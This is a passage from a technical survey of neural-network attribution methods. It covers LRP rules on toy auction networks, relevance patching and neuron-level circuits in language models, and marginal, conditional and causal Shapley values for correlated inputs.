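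LRP-0 assigns a relevance of 1,100 to the first bid and 0 to the second in all three networks. In A, the sum neuron has an activation of 2,000 and the gap neuron has 200. The output weights of ½ turn these into relevances of 1,000 and 100. The sum neuron's relevance splits into 550 for the first bid and 450 for the second. The bids contribute 1,100 and −900 to the gap neuron, so its relevance splits into 550 and −450, which brings the totals to 1,100 and 0. In B, the first bid gets 1,100 from the gap neuron, and the second gets −900 from the gap neuron and 900 from its own neuron. In C, the only active neuron passes all 1,100 to the first bid.

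The three results agree because LRP-0 is gradient times input in a ReLU network.

The scores change under LRP-γ if γ is so large that only positive weights count:

| Network | Active neuron | Relevance | To first bid | To second bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x₁ + x₂)⁺ | 1,000 | 550 | 450 |
| A | (x₁ − x₂)⁺ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A | total | 1,100 | 650 | 450 |
| B | (x₂)⁺ | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| B | (x₁ − x₂)⁺ | 200 | 200 | 0 |
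| B | total | 1,100 | 200 | 900 |
| C | (x₁)⁺ | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 |

A moderate γ also gives a different result for each network. With γ = 1, A gives about (719, 381), B gives (338, 762) and C still gives (1100, 0).

The scores follow the order in which each network builds up the price. B's scores are what each bid adds if the second bidder arrives first, and C's are what each adds if the first bidder does. A's scores are the average of the two, which is the Shapley value for any two positive bids. Letzgus and colleagues note that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, tends to bring LRP closer to the Shapley value. In A, LRP reaches it exactly, but in B the scores overshoot it and end up as far away as the LRP-0 scores were, on the other side.

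LRP-0 can also depend on the form of the network if the nonlinearity isn't a ReLU. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP multiplies by f(z)/z, the ratio of a neuron's output to its input, where the chain rule uses the derivative. For example, a network with a single sigmoid neuron outputs 0.525 at x = 0.1, and LRP-0 attributes all of it to x. If the network instead computes the same function as ½ + ½tanh(x/2), LRP-0 attributes the constant ½ to a bias and only 0.025 to x. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP did not produce meaningful scores for networks with sigmoid neurons, probably because the ratio can become extremely large when z is close to zero.

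### Should the scores depend on the network?

LRP-γ violates implementation invariance, so its scores depend on the form of the network as well as the function it computes. All three networks return the same price, but a seller who wants to know how that price depends on the bids would get a different answer from each. A model's owner could also choose among equivalent networks until the scores looked acceptable. For example, rewriting B as C lowers the losing bidder's score from 900 to 0 without changing any predictions.

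The defence is that LRP explains a computation, and the three networks compute the maximum in different ways. Switching off the neuron (x₁ − x₂)⁺ reveals the difference, since the output falls to 1,000 in A and to 900 in B, while C has no such neuron. An engineer who wants to prune network B needs to know that most of its output passes through a neuron connected only to the second bid. A method that gives all three networks the same scores can't provide that information.

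This is a good reason to accept scores that depend on the network, but it doesn't justify the particular scores that LRP-γ gives. In B, the second bid enters once with a weight of 1 and once with a weight of −1. The two effects cancel as long as the first bid is higher, so small changes in the losing bid don't affect the price. With a large γ, the negative weight is left out of the score, although it is as much a part of the computation as the positive one. The score of 900 correctly describes one route through the network, but it would mislead anyone who took it as the effect of the bid.

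### The reference price and the disentanglement assumption

Suppose the seller values the item at 1,000 and won't accept less. The seller now wants to know why the price is 1,100 and not 1,000. The natural answer is that the first bidder accounts for the whole difference, because the second wouldn't buy the item even at 1,000.

A user can answer this question with integrated gradients by choosing a baseline at which the price is 1,000. Many pairs of bids give that price, and the scores depend on which pair the user picks. They are (100, 0) from the baseline (1000, 900) but about (183, −83) from (0, 1000). Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging over several baselines, or keeping the zero baseline and explaining max(0, f(x) − 1000). For this clipped function, occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give (100, 0).

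LRP has no baseline to adjust. Changing the bias in the last layer can subtract 1,000 from the output, but LRP usually treats biases as unexplained, so the bidders' scores would stay essentially the same. The assumption of a reasonably disentangled network can also fail here because, as Letzgus and colleagues point out, a network may not separate the effects that explain small differences around the reference price.

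In network A, the sum neuron represents the coarse effect, the general level of the bids. The gap neuron represents the fine effect, which matters more in explaining why the price is above 1,000. But the sum neuron receives 1,000 of the 1,100 units of relevance, so it largely determines the scores. Rescaling the scores from (650, 450) to a total of 100 gives about (59, 41), which still attributes two fifths of the seller's gain to the losing bidder.

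### Retraining and restructuring

One of the two remedies Letzgus and colleagues propose is to train a second network to predict f(x) − 1,000 for inputs in a chosen range of prices, and then apply LRP to that network. They keep the last layer's biases fixed during this retraining, because otherwise the network could learn to subtract 1,000 in those biases and change nothing else.

Retraining works with any architecture, but the new network may make its predictions in a different way. It could pick up a flaw that the original doesn't have, or lose one that the user needed to find. In the paper's chemistry example, Letzgus and colleagues trained a network to predict the energy that holds molecules together, then retrained it with a reference value based on molecules that have only single bonds. The retrained network's scores distinguished single from double bonds much more clearly. The two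 networks had similar average errors, 0.017 and 0.015 electronvolts. But when the researchers stretched one bond in a molecule, the original predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained network predicted 2.46. The clearer scores therefore explained a network that behaved differently from the original on distorted molecules.

The other remedy, restructuring, rewrites the last layers without training so that the output is exactly f(x) − 1,000. It requires the last two layers to be a ReLU layer and a linear layer. The first step is to find reference activations that would produce an output of 1,000. The procedure, which the paper calls flooding, is to subtract the same amount t from every activation and set any negative result to zero, with t chosen so that the remaining activations give the reference output. In network A, t is 100, which leaves reference activations of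 1,900 for the sum neuron and 100 for the gap neuron.

The next step is to build these differences into the network. A ReLU minus a constant ã is not a standard neuron, but one can replace it with three neurons that are:

ReLU(z) − ã = ReLU(z − ã) + ReLU(−z) − ReLU(ã − z)

The sum and gap neurons now each contribute 50 to the output. With a large γ in the first layer and biases left out of the propagation, the bidders' scores are 77.5 and 22.5. This is closer to the natural answer of (100, 0) than rescaling gave, but the losing bidder still gets some credit. The same procedure gives (50, 50) in network B and (100, 0) in network C, so after restructuring the scores still depend on the form of the network, but less than before.

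Letzgus and colleagues tested both remedies on five small datasets with 4 to 13 features, including house prices and the progression of diabetes. They trained networks with 256 hidden neurons and compared the LRP-γ scores with Shapley values of the clipped function. Retraining lowered the mean squared error by about 17%, and restructuring by 22%, compared with simply rescaling the original scores. The reduction from restructuring ranged from about 15% on a dataset of maximums to 34% on a synthetic nonlinear function.

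In some cases, the scores still differed greatly from the Shapley values after restructuring. For house prices at the highest reference value, restructuring lowered the error from 0.83 to 0.61, on a scale where random scores with the right total have an error of 1. Agreement with the Shapley value is only one possible standard. Someone who prefers integrated gradients would want the scores for the original auction to be (1100, 0) rather than (650, 450).

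Restructuring had a larger advantage in networks with only 20 hidden neurons. According to the paper, a large network can scatter one coarse effect over many neurons, and flooding then wrongly treats each small part as a fine effect. Exact rewriting therefore can't make up for a representation that mixes coarse and fine effects.

The method also works on larger models that have suitable final layers. Letzgus and colleagues restructured a network that estimates people's ages from images. For a photograph of a 96-year-old, all the facial features counted towards an age above 10, but mainly the area around the eyes counted towards an age above 80.

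### Looking for separate directions first

An effect spread over several neurons may still have its own direction, meaning a weighted combination of activations. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) look for such directions before assigning scores to pixels.

They insert a virtual layer that rotates the activations into new coordinates and then rotates them back. The two rotations cancel, so the network's output doesn't change, but LRP can now assign relevance to the new coordinates. If the columns of the matrix Uₖ are the directions in group k, the relevance of that group is

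Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc), with cⱼ = Rⱼ / aⱼ

Here a is the list of activations, and c measures how the output responds to each of them. Suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and 1 and relevances of 4 and −1, so c = (2, −1). The neurons seem to work against each other. The direction (1, 1)/√2, which represents their sum, gets a relevance of (3/√2)(1/√2) = 1.5. The direction (1, −1)/√2, which represents their difference, gets (1/√2)(3/√2) = 1.5. The total is still 3, but now both directions support the prediction.

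Every rotation conserves relevance, so choosing one requires another criterion. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) picks the directions with the highest average relevance over many images of a class. These are the eigenvectors of E[acᵀ + caᵀ] with the largest eigenvalues. Principal component analysis (PCA) does not use c, so it can pick a direction in which activations vary a lot without affecting the output.

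Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the activations into several groups of directions. It favours groups that are highly relevant to some images and avoids solutions in which one group has nearly all the relevance. Another backward pass gives each group its own heatmap. For the class "basketball" in VGG-16, four groups highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. The ordinary LRP heatmap combines all of these, so it can't show why a pixel was relevant.

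Concept relevance propagation uses the same kind of filtered backward pass on the network's existing feature maps, without a rotation. The user keeps the relevance that flows through one feature map, discards the rest at that layer and propagates what remains back to the pixels. This works well if each feature map stands for one concept.

Chormai and colleagues compared the directions with a deletion test on image patches, where a lower score is better. On one version of VGG-16 with LRP, they kept only a single direction of one layer's activations:

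| What the explanation kept | Score |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 9.28 |
| The top PCA direction | 7.92 |
| The most relevant feature map | 7.67 |
| The full layer | 5.97 |
| The top PRCA direction | 5.36 |

The single PRCA direction gave a better ranking than the whole layer, possibly because it left out signals that count against the class. The same happened on another version of VGG-16, but on two other image networks the whole layer did slightly better.

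The test of DRSA removed patches according to all four heatmaps at once. On the first VGG-16, DRSA scored 2.81, compared with 4.07 for four random groups and 3.20 for a simpler version that ignored how the output responds. On the image network NFNet-F0, DRSA and the simpler version tied at 1.96. Most of the benefit on that network came from structure in the activations rather than from the relevance scores.

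PRCA and DRSA still need access to every layer when they are used with LRP. They also work with integrated gradients, whose scores for the chosen layer have the same form. Both methods are limited because a rotation of D neurons has only D perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, some of those concepts must share directions.

### Scores for units inside a language model

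Researchers who study language models use LRP scores for internal units to find circuits, which are small sets of units that together produce a particular behaviour.

Activation patching tests an internal unit directly and resembles occlusion inside the network. It runs the model on two prompts, copies the unit's activation from the second run into the first, and records how much the output changes. Each unit needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all units at once by multiplying each unit's change in activation by the gradient. It takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, but the gradient of a deep network is often noisy.

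Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with the LRP coefficient ρ, which for a single activation is its relevance divided by the activation. This is relevance patching:

score of unit n = (activation in second run − activation in first run) · ρ(n)

Suppose a gate multiplies an activation n by itself, so the output is n². At n = 1 the gradient is 2, and the LRP rule for gates halves it to 1. Changing n from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1. Relevance patching predicts this exactly, while attribution patching predicts a fall of 2. Changing n from 1 to 2 raises the output by 3, but attribution patching predicts a rise of 2 and relevance patching a rise of 1. LRP coefficients are therefore more accurate for some changes and less accurate for others, so any overall advantage has to be established by tests on real models.

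Jafari and colleagues ran such a test with 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other. The model must name the recipient, and the second prompt in each pair swaps the two people. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers (MLPs) in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching also did better overall on the other seven models, which had up to 7 billion parameters.

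This method's rules treat attention weights as constants, so a unit that matters only because it changes which tokens the model attends to gets no credit. The choice of run also matters, because the coefficients come from only one of the two. In the example with n², the coefficients are zero at n = 0, so the predicted effect of raising n to 1 is zero instead of 1. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) copies activations from the clean prompt into the run on the corrupted prompt, and takes its coefficients from the corrupted run.

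*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that needs no second prompt. It starts from the vector that represents the target token in the output layer and passes it backwards through a linearised copy of the model. A component's score is the product of its output and the propagated vector. The method treats softmax as AttnLRP does, so it does not satisfy completeness exactly.

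### How few neurons a circuit needs

Many researchers have avoided using neurons as the units of a circuit because they believed neurons mix unrelated concepts. They often use features from sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It reproduces the activations imperfectly, so part of what the model computes remains unexplained.

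In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this step is necessary. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured its preference for "are" over "is". They ranked the internal units, kept the top ones as the circuit and set all others to their average activations. If the circuit is good, the preference remains when only the circuit is active and disappears when only the circuit is removed.

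With relevance patching, about 200 MLP neurons came close to meeting both conditions. The model has roughly 459,000 such neurons for each token. Neuron circuits found with relevance patching were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were somewhat larger, even though that method used ten backward passes and relevance patching used only one.

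The choice of unit had an even larger effect than the choice of method. Arora and colleagues measured each neuron's activation directly after the nonlinearity, whereas earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, in which a further matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from MLP outputs needed about 100 times as many units. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning concepts with individual neurons. Nothing comparable favors particular coordinates in the MLP's output.

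These results depend on a simple grammatical task. In a second experiment, the model had to work out which state a city is in and then name the state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

Even a small set of useful neurons can contain strong interactions. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, used LRP-modified gradients to choose which attention-head neurons to change so that a model would perform a task without examples, such as translating English into French. Changing 1 to 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of the total, was usually enough across 12 tasks and three models. But even among the 16 neurons with the highest predicted effects on the translation task, some lowered the score of the correct word. The best strength for one neuron also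 depended on how they changed another. They therefore used the LRP scores only as a starting point and refined the set repeatedly.

LRP is also used in tools that read out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads out these concepts by averaging derivatives over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which uses LRP in its backward passes, an idea taken from the earlier R-lens. The J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. LRP can't explain its advantage over the R-lens, since both use it. The main change was to group similar activations and discard the groups that gave poor readings.

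### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Observations like this led to the belief that a single neuron can respond to unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. If superposition is common, a neuron's relevance may combine several effects, and LRP could pass that relevance to inputs that had little to do with the prediction.

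Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Neurons that seem to mix concepts often started with one concept and then came to detect neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

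Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single role and how many weak activations are counted. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports part of the argument with experiments on a different Qwen model. Most neurons had a single role or one that was far more important than the others, although some mixed unrelated concepts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

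That figure may not be typical. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% limit. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest needed 21.5%. Because the largest model has so many more neurons, it still needed about twenty times as many in total. A larger model can therefore use a smaller share of its neurons and still leave a person with far more to examine.

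In a more specific test, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts that activate it are about unrelated subjects, but it adds the same word to the output each time. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so a neuron can have one clear role without any fact depending on it alone.

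LRP explains one prediction at a time, so a result about single cases is more useful for it than a count of everything a neuron responds to. A neuron that stands for "John" in two unrelated contexts causes no confusion if only one of them is present. Still, these studies examined the roles of neurons, not the accuracy of LRP scores, so they support the disentanglement assumption only indirectly. The patching and circuit experiments of Jafari and colleagues, Arora and colleagues and Ernst and colleagues are direct evidence, because they changed units that LRP had ranked and measured the result. But they mostly tested rankings of internal units, and a correct ranking of neurons doesn't guarantee that the next steps divide the relevance correctly among the prompt's words.

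Neurons with clear meanings don't guarantee this in the auction either. Every neuron in networks B and C has an exact description, such as "the second bid" or "the amount by which the first bid exceeds the second", but LRP-γ with a large γ still gives the losing bidder 900 in one network and zero in the other.

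## What each method does with correlated inputs when the model is fixed

Inputs often carry overlapping information. For example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and heavier patients usually have larger waists. Even when the model is fixed, an attribution method then has to divide credit between inputs that can substitute for each other, and it may have to evaluate the model on combinations of values that rarely occur.

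### Two inputs that can replace each other

Suppose an alarm sounds if at least one of two smoke detectors reports smoke:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Both detectors report smoke, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. The baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

- Occlusion gives (0, 0). Removing either input leaves the output at 1, although removing both lowers it to 0.
- Integrated gradients gives (½, ½). Both inputs rise together, and the output reaches 1 when they are halfway. Each derivative is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second.
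- The Shapley value also gives (½, ½). Whichever input comes first adds 1, and the other adds nothing.

The LRP scores depend on the network. Here are two ReLU networks that give the same output unless x₁ + x₂ is negative:

D = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

E = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

In D, the hidden neuron is off at (1, 1) and the whole output comes from the constant, so LRP-0 gives (0, 0). In E, the hidden neurons have activations of 2 and 1 and relevances of 2 and −1. The neuron without a bias passes 1 to each input. If the other neuron's bias receives its share of relevance, that neuron passes −1 to each input, and the totals are again (0, 0). If biases receive no relevance, it passes −½ to each input, and the totals are (½, ½).

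Occlusion's scores of 0 correctly measure the effect of losing only one detector, because the alarm would still sound. It would be dangerous to conclude from them that both detectors are unnecessary and remove them. Removing both inputs changes the output by 1, while the scores sum to 0, and this difference reveals the redundancy.

The zeros from LRP-0 come from saturation, not redundancy. LRP-0 can also give zero to a single saturated input that has no substitute, as in the earlier example.

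### Combinations that never occur

Now suppose the detectors hang side by side and always give the same reading. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then never occur, but occlusion and the Shapley value both depend on the model's output for them. If the model were a network trained on these readings instead of a formula written by hand, the training data would not determine its output for those inputs.

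Integrated gradients keeps the two readings equal here because its path is a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). This works only when the data lie along a straight line between the baseline and the input. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the other two. Halfway between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), all three features are ½, but the product of the first two is ¼. Marginal replacement also breaks this rule, because it draws the third feature independently of the other two.

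A model can behave very differently on such inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across a dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. Permutation importance scores a feature for a whole dataset rather than for one prediction, but shuffling is a form of marginal replacement. In one of their examples, a model uses both pregnancy and gender, and shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

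One simulation used random forests trained on 200 examples in which the target was x₁ plus noise. The irrelevant feature x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Near the data, the predictions depended almost entirely on x₁, as they should. Further away, where x₁ was high and x₂ low or the reverse, they depended on both. The training set had almost no examples there, so each tree predicted the average of examples from one end of the data or the other. Shuffling x₂ moved many examples into this region and made x₂ look important.

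They also tested a target that was a weighted sum of ten features plus noise, with 2,000 training examples. When the correlation between x₁ and x₂ was 0.9, both features ranked above three others with the same true weight in random forests and small neural networks, and often above a feature with a larger weight. Linear models kept the correct order despite the correlation, because they extend the same pattern beyond the data.

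Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, found similar errors in explanations of single predictions. They generated examples with 20 features, which were normally all noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the examples, which they treated as outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model identified the outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five features.

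Shapley values with marginal replacement failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers with very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors. The marginal method combined features from examples with a hidden value of 0 and examples with a hidden value of 1, which created new outliers during the calculation.

A model's owner can also exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on realistic inputs but behaves differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanation makes the model look fair.

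### Does LRP avoid the problem?

LRP runs the model only on the input being explained, so it never needs the output for a pregnant man or a spliced image. However, it reads weights that the data may not have determined. Suppose two inputs are always equal. These three models then give the same output for every example in the data:

| Model | LRP-0 scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) |
| x₂ | (0, 1) |
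| 5x₁ − 4x₂ | (5, −4) |

The models' outputs differ only when the two inputs differ, which never happens in the data. LRP-0 still gives each model a different pair of scores, although it evaluates no unrealistic inputs. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same three pairs, and so do marginal Shapley values if the features average zero. A derivative with respect to x₁ describes a change in x₁ alone, which moves away from the data even when it starts at a realistic input.

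LRP also has reference points, the root points of deep Taylor decomposition, although the user doesn't choose them directly. In the earlier example with two hidden neurons and the input (1, 2), LRP-γ with γ = 1 uses the root point (0.5, 1.5) for one neuron and (0, 0) for the other. One explanation therefore uses two reference inputs, and the rule doesn't require either to be realistic.

Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods by their hidden choices, such as the reference input, the path and the meaning of an absent feature. For LRP, they say the choice is in the conservation rule, which determines what quantity the method passes backwards. The smoke detector example is consistent with this, since a decision about biases changed the scores from 0 to ½. LRP avoids the error that comes from running the model on unrealistic inputs, but the user still has to justify the rule.

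### Marginal and conditional replacement on the same model

The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores its second input. Suppose both inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the input to explain is (1, 1). With marginal replacement, the known value of x₂ has no effect on the expected output. With conditional replacement, it does, because x₁ averages 0.9 among examples with x₂ = 1:

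| Known features | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal Shapley values are (1, 0), and the conditional ones are (0.55, 0.45). In the conditional version, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, which averages to 0.55, while x₂ adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.45.

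Conditional occlusion gives (0.1, 0), because learning x₁ when x₂ is known raises the expected output by 0.1, and learning x₂ when x₁ is known doesn't change it. The scores sum to a tenth of the output. For a correlation of ρ, the conditional Shapley values are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2, and the conditional occlusion scores are 1 − ρ and 0. As ρ approaches 1, the Shapley values approach an even split, while the occlusion score for x₁ approaches 0 and the score for x₂ stays there.

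Conditional occlusion never gives credit to an input the model ignores, since the other inputs determine the output. Conditional Shapley values can give credit to an ignored input x₂ because they also include how much knowing x₂ changes the expected output when x₁ is missing.

### The dispute over which replacement is right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal replacement. They distinguish the features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Changing one entry does not change the person or the other entries. To find the effect of fixing some entries, one should therefore draw the rest from their usual joint distribution, without conditioning on the fixed values. This keeps the correlations among the replaced features but breaks their correlations with the fixed ones.

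The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world, because the entries always cause the model's output. Lundberg and Lee, whose work is the basis of the SHAP software, defined their scores with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal version correct and the original definition wrong, so they warn against "improving" the software by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

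Frye and colleagues argue for conditional replacement. Its scores depend only on the model's outputs for realistic inputs, so two models with the same outputs on those inputs get the same explanation. The conditional Shapley values are (½, ½) for each of the three models x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂.

They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The retrained network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal score for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar. An auditor who used marginal replacement might conclude that the retraining had removed a bias, although almost all the predictions were the same.

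The conditional score has its own weakness as evidence of bias. In the example f = x₁, it gives 0.45 to an input that the model ignores. If that input were a person's sex, the score would not show whether the model used x₁ as a substitute for sex or for a legitimate reason. Chen and colleagues also suggest using conditional values to detect hidden dependence on an excluded feature, but they note that a simple correlation analysis could find such substitutes too.

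Frye and colleagues also used survey data on drug use to predict whether people had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 combinations of ten features and computed how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results closely matched the conditional Shapley values of a single forest trained on all ten. This supports reading conditional values as a measure of how much information each feature carries about the target, provided the model predicts the target well.

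Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" because marginal replacement relies on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs, while conditional replacement requires a separate model of how the features are related. Conditional scores also depend on which features the explanation includes, which Kumar and colleagues prove for a duplicated feature. Under their formulas, adding an exact copy of x₂ changes the conditional Shapley values for f = x₁ from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). The score of x₁, the only input the model uses, falls by more than a quarter even though the model and its predictions stay the same.

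Chen and colleagues' view that the choice depends on the purpose settles much of the dispute, but being "true to the model" can still mean explaining the function for every possible input or only for inputs the model will actually receive. The difference between x₁ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ matters if a sensor might fail or an applicant might change one entry alone, but not if the two inputs will always be equal. Marginal replacement is the better choice when someone can change inputs separately, though its average may still include many changes that nobody could make.

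The choice may matter less to the people who read the explanations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with explanations from eight versions of the Shapley value, including versions with fixed baselines, marginal replacement and conditional replacement. Across 3,735 reviews, no version improved the participants' performance, but the explanations made them more confident. The study left out versions that use a generative model or causal assumptions because they are too slow for the services it examined.

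### Adding causal assumptions

A third approach replaces features according to how they affect each other in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes scores that measure a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its indirect effect through other features. For f = x₁, these scores depend on the causal relationship between x₁ and x₂. If x₁ causes x₂, or a third factor causes both, setting x₂ to 1 does not change x₁, and the scores are (1, 0). If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 raises the expected value of x₁ to 0.9, and the scores are (0.55, 0.45). The conditional scores therefore match the causal ones only when x₂ causes x₁.

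Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, call the conditional method's mistake in the other cases "causal reversal", because it gives an effect credit that belongs to its cause. They also criticise marginal replacement for leaving out indirect effects. Their method, DAG-SHAP, follows the arrows of a causal graph and intervenes on one at a time to separate a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features.

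The drawback is that someone must supply the graph. The correlation of 0.9 is compatible with all three causal explanations above, so data on these two features alone cannot show which one is right. Experts who disagree about the graph will also disagree about the scores.

### Filling in missing features realistically

Conditional replacement requires estimating how the missing features vary given the remaining ones, and almost every one of the 2ᵈ sets of features needs its own estimate.

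*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) describes two ways to estimate a model's average output when some features are missing. The first is to draw realistic values for the missing features, run the model on each completed input and average the outputs. The values can come from similar training examples, an assumed distribution such as the normal, or a generative model. The second is to train a regression to predict the model's output from the remaining features. This avoids generating inputs, but it also leaves users with no completed inputs to check for realism.

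Olsen and Christensen tested many estimators on simulated data with eight features and correlations of up to 0.9 between neighbouring features. Methods that assumed a normal or similar distribution were the most accurate on normally distributed data, but they became notably worse when the distribution changed. TabPFN, a network that makes predictions for new tables without retraining, beat the generative models at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. Across the simulated and real datasets, it was usually the best method or only slightly worse than the best. The comparison covered only datasets small enough that every set of features could be evaluated.

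Errors in the estimated relationship pass directly into the scores. For f = x₁, estimating the correlation as 0.7 instead of 0.9 changes the scores from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.65, 0.35). Users usually can't tell how large such errors are. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that two software packages for conditional importance, shapr and xplainfi, provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

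For images, the estimate comes from inpainting. If the generative model restores a removed dog, conditional occlusion gives the dog a score near zero, as it does to x₁ in the example when the correlation is close to 1.

A less demanding remedy is to restrict how far a replacement can move from the data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, do this for permutation importance. Their method has four steps:

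1. Convert every feature to a normal distribution by matching ranks, so that the median becomes 0, for example.
2. Predict the feature of interest from the others and record the errors of these predictions.
3. Shuffle the errors among the examples and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original units.

Shuffling the errors changes only the part of a feature that the others don't predict. In an example with two features correlated at 0.95, ordinary shuffling scattered points far from the data, while this method kept them within the original cloud. Without the conversion in the first step, some points still fell outside the possible range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new points follow the original distribution exactly if the converted features are jointly normal. As with conditional occlusion, a feature's importance reflects only the information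 it doesn't share with the others, so two near-copies can both appear unimportant.

### Paths that follow the data

Integrated gradients can follow a curved path through realistic inputs instead of a straight line. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Manifold Integrated Gradients, which uses a generative model to learn the surface the data lie on and follows a shortest route along it. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes Denoising Diffusion Path, which uses a diffusion model to keep the intermediate images close to the training data.

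To see what this changes, suppose x₂ is always the square of x₁. For f(x) = x₁x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives scores of (½, ½). The path that follows the data runs through the points (t, t²) and gives

∫₀¹ t² dt = ⅓ and ∫₀¹ t · 2t dt = ⅔

The total is still 1, but more of it goes to x₂. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) show in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that the path affects the scores only if the features interact in the model.

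A path through realistic inputs therefore does not remove the influence of unrealistic ones. Consider the model

f(x) = x₁ + 5(x₂ − x₁²)

On the data, the bracket is zero, so the model returns x₁. The path that follows the data gives scores of (−4, 5), the same as the straight line. Every point on the path is realistic, but each derivative measures the effect of changing one feature without the other, which depends on how the model behaves away from the data.

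Kavak and Wachinger also tested whether such paths improve explanations of image classifiers. They used two generative models that turn an image into noise and back, and took the resulting sequence of images as the path. This changes both the path and the baseline, so they tested the two changes separately on three datasets and two classifiers:

- When they replaced the curved path with a straight line between the same endpoints, the quality of the scores stayed the same or improved.
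- When they gave each image the noise baseline of a different image, the results of the deletion test improved in every setting.
- When they replaced the generated baseline with ordinary random noise, the results matched or beat those of both generative models.
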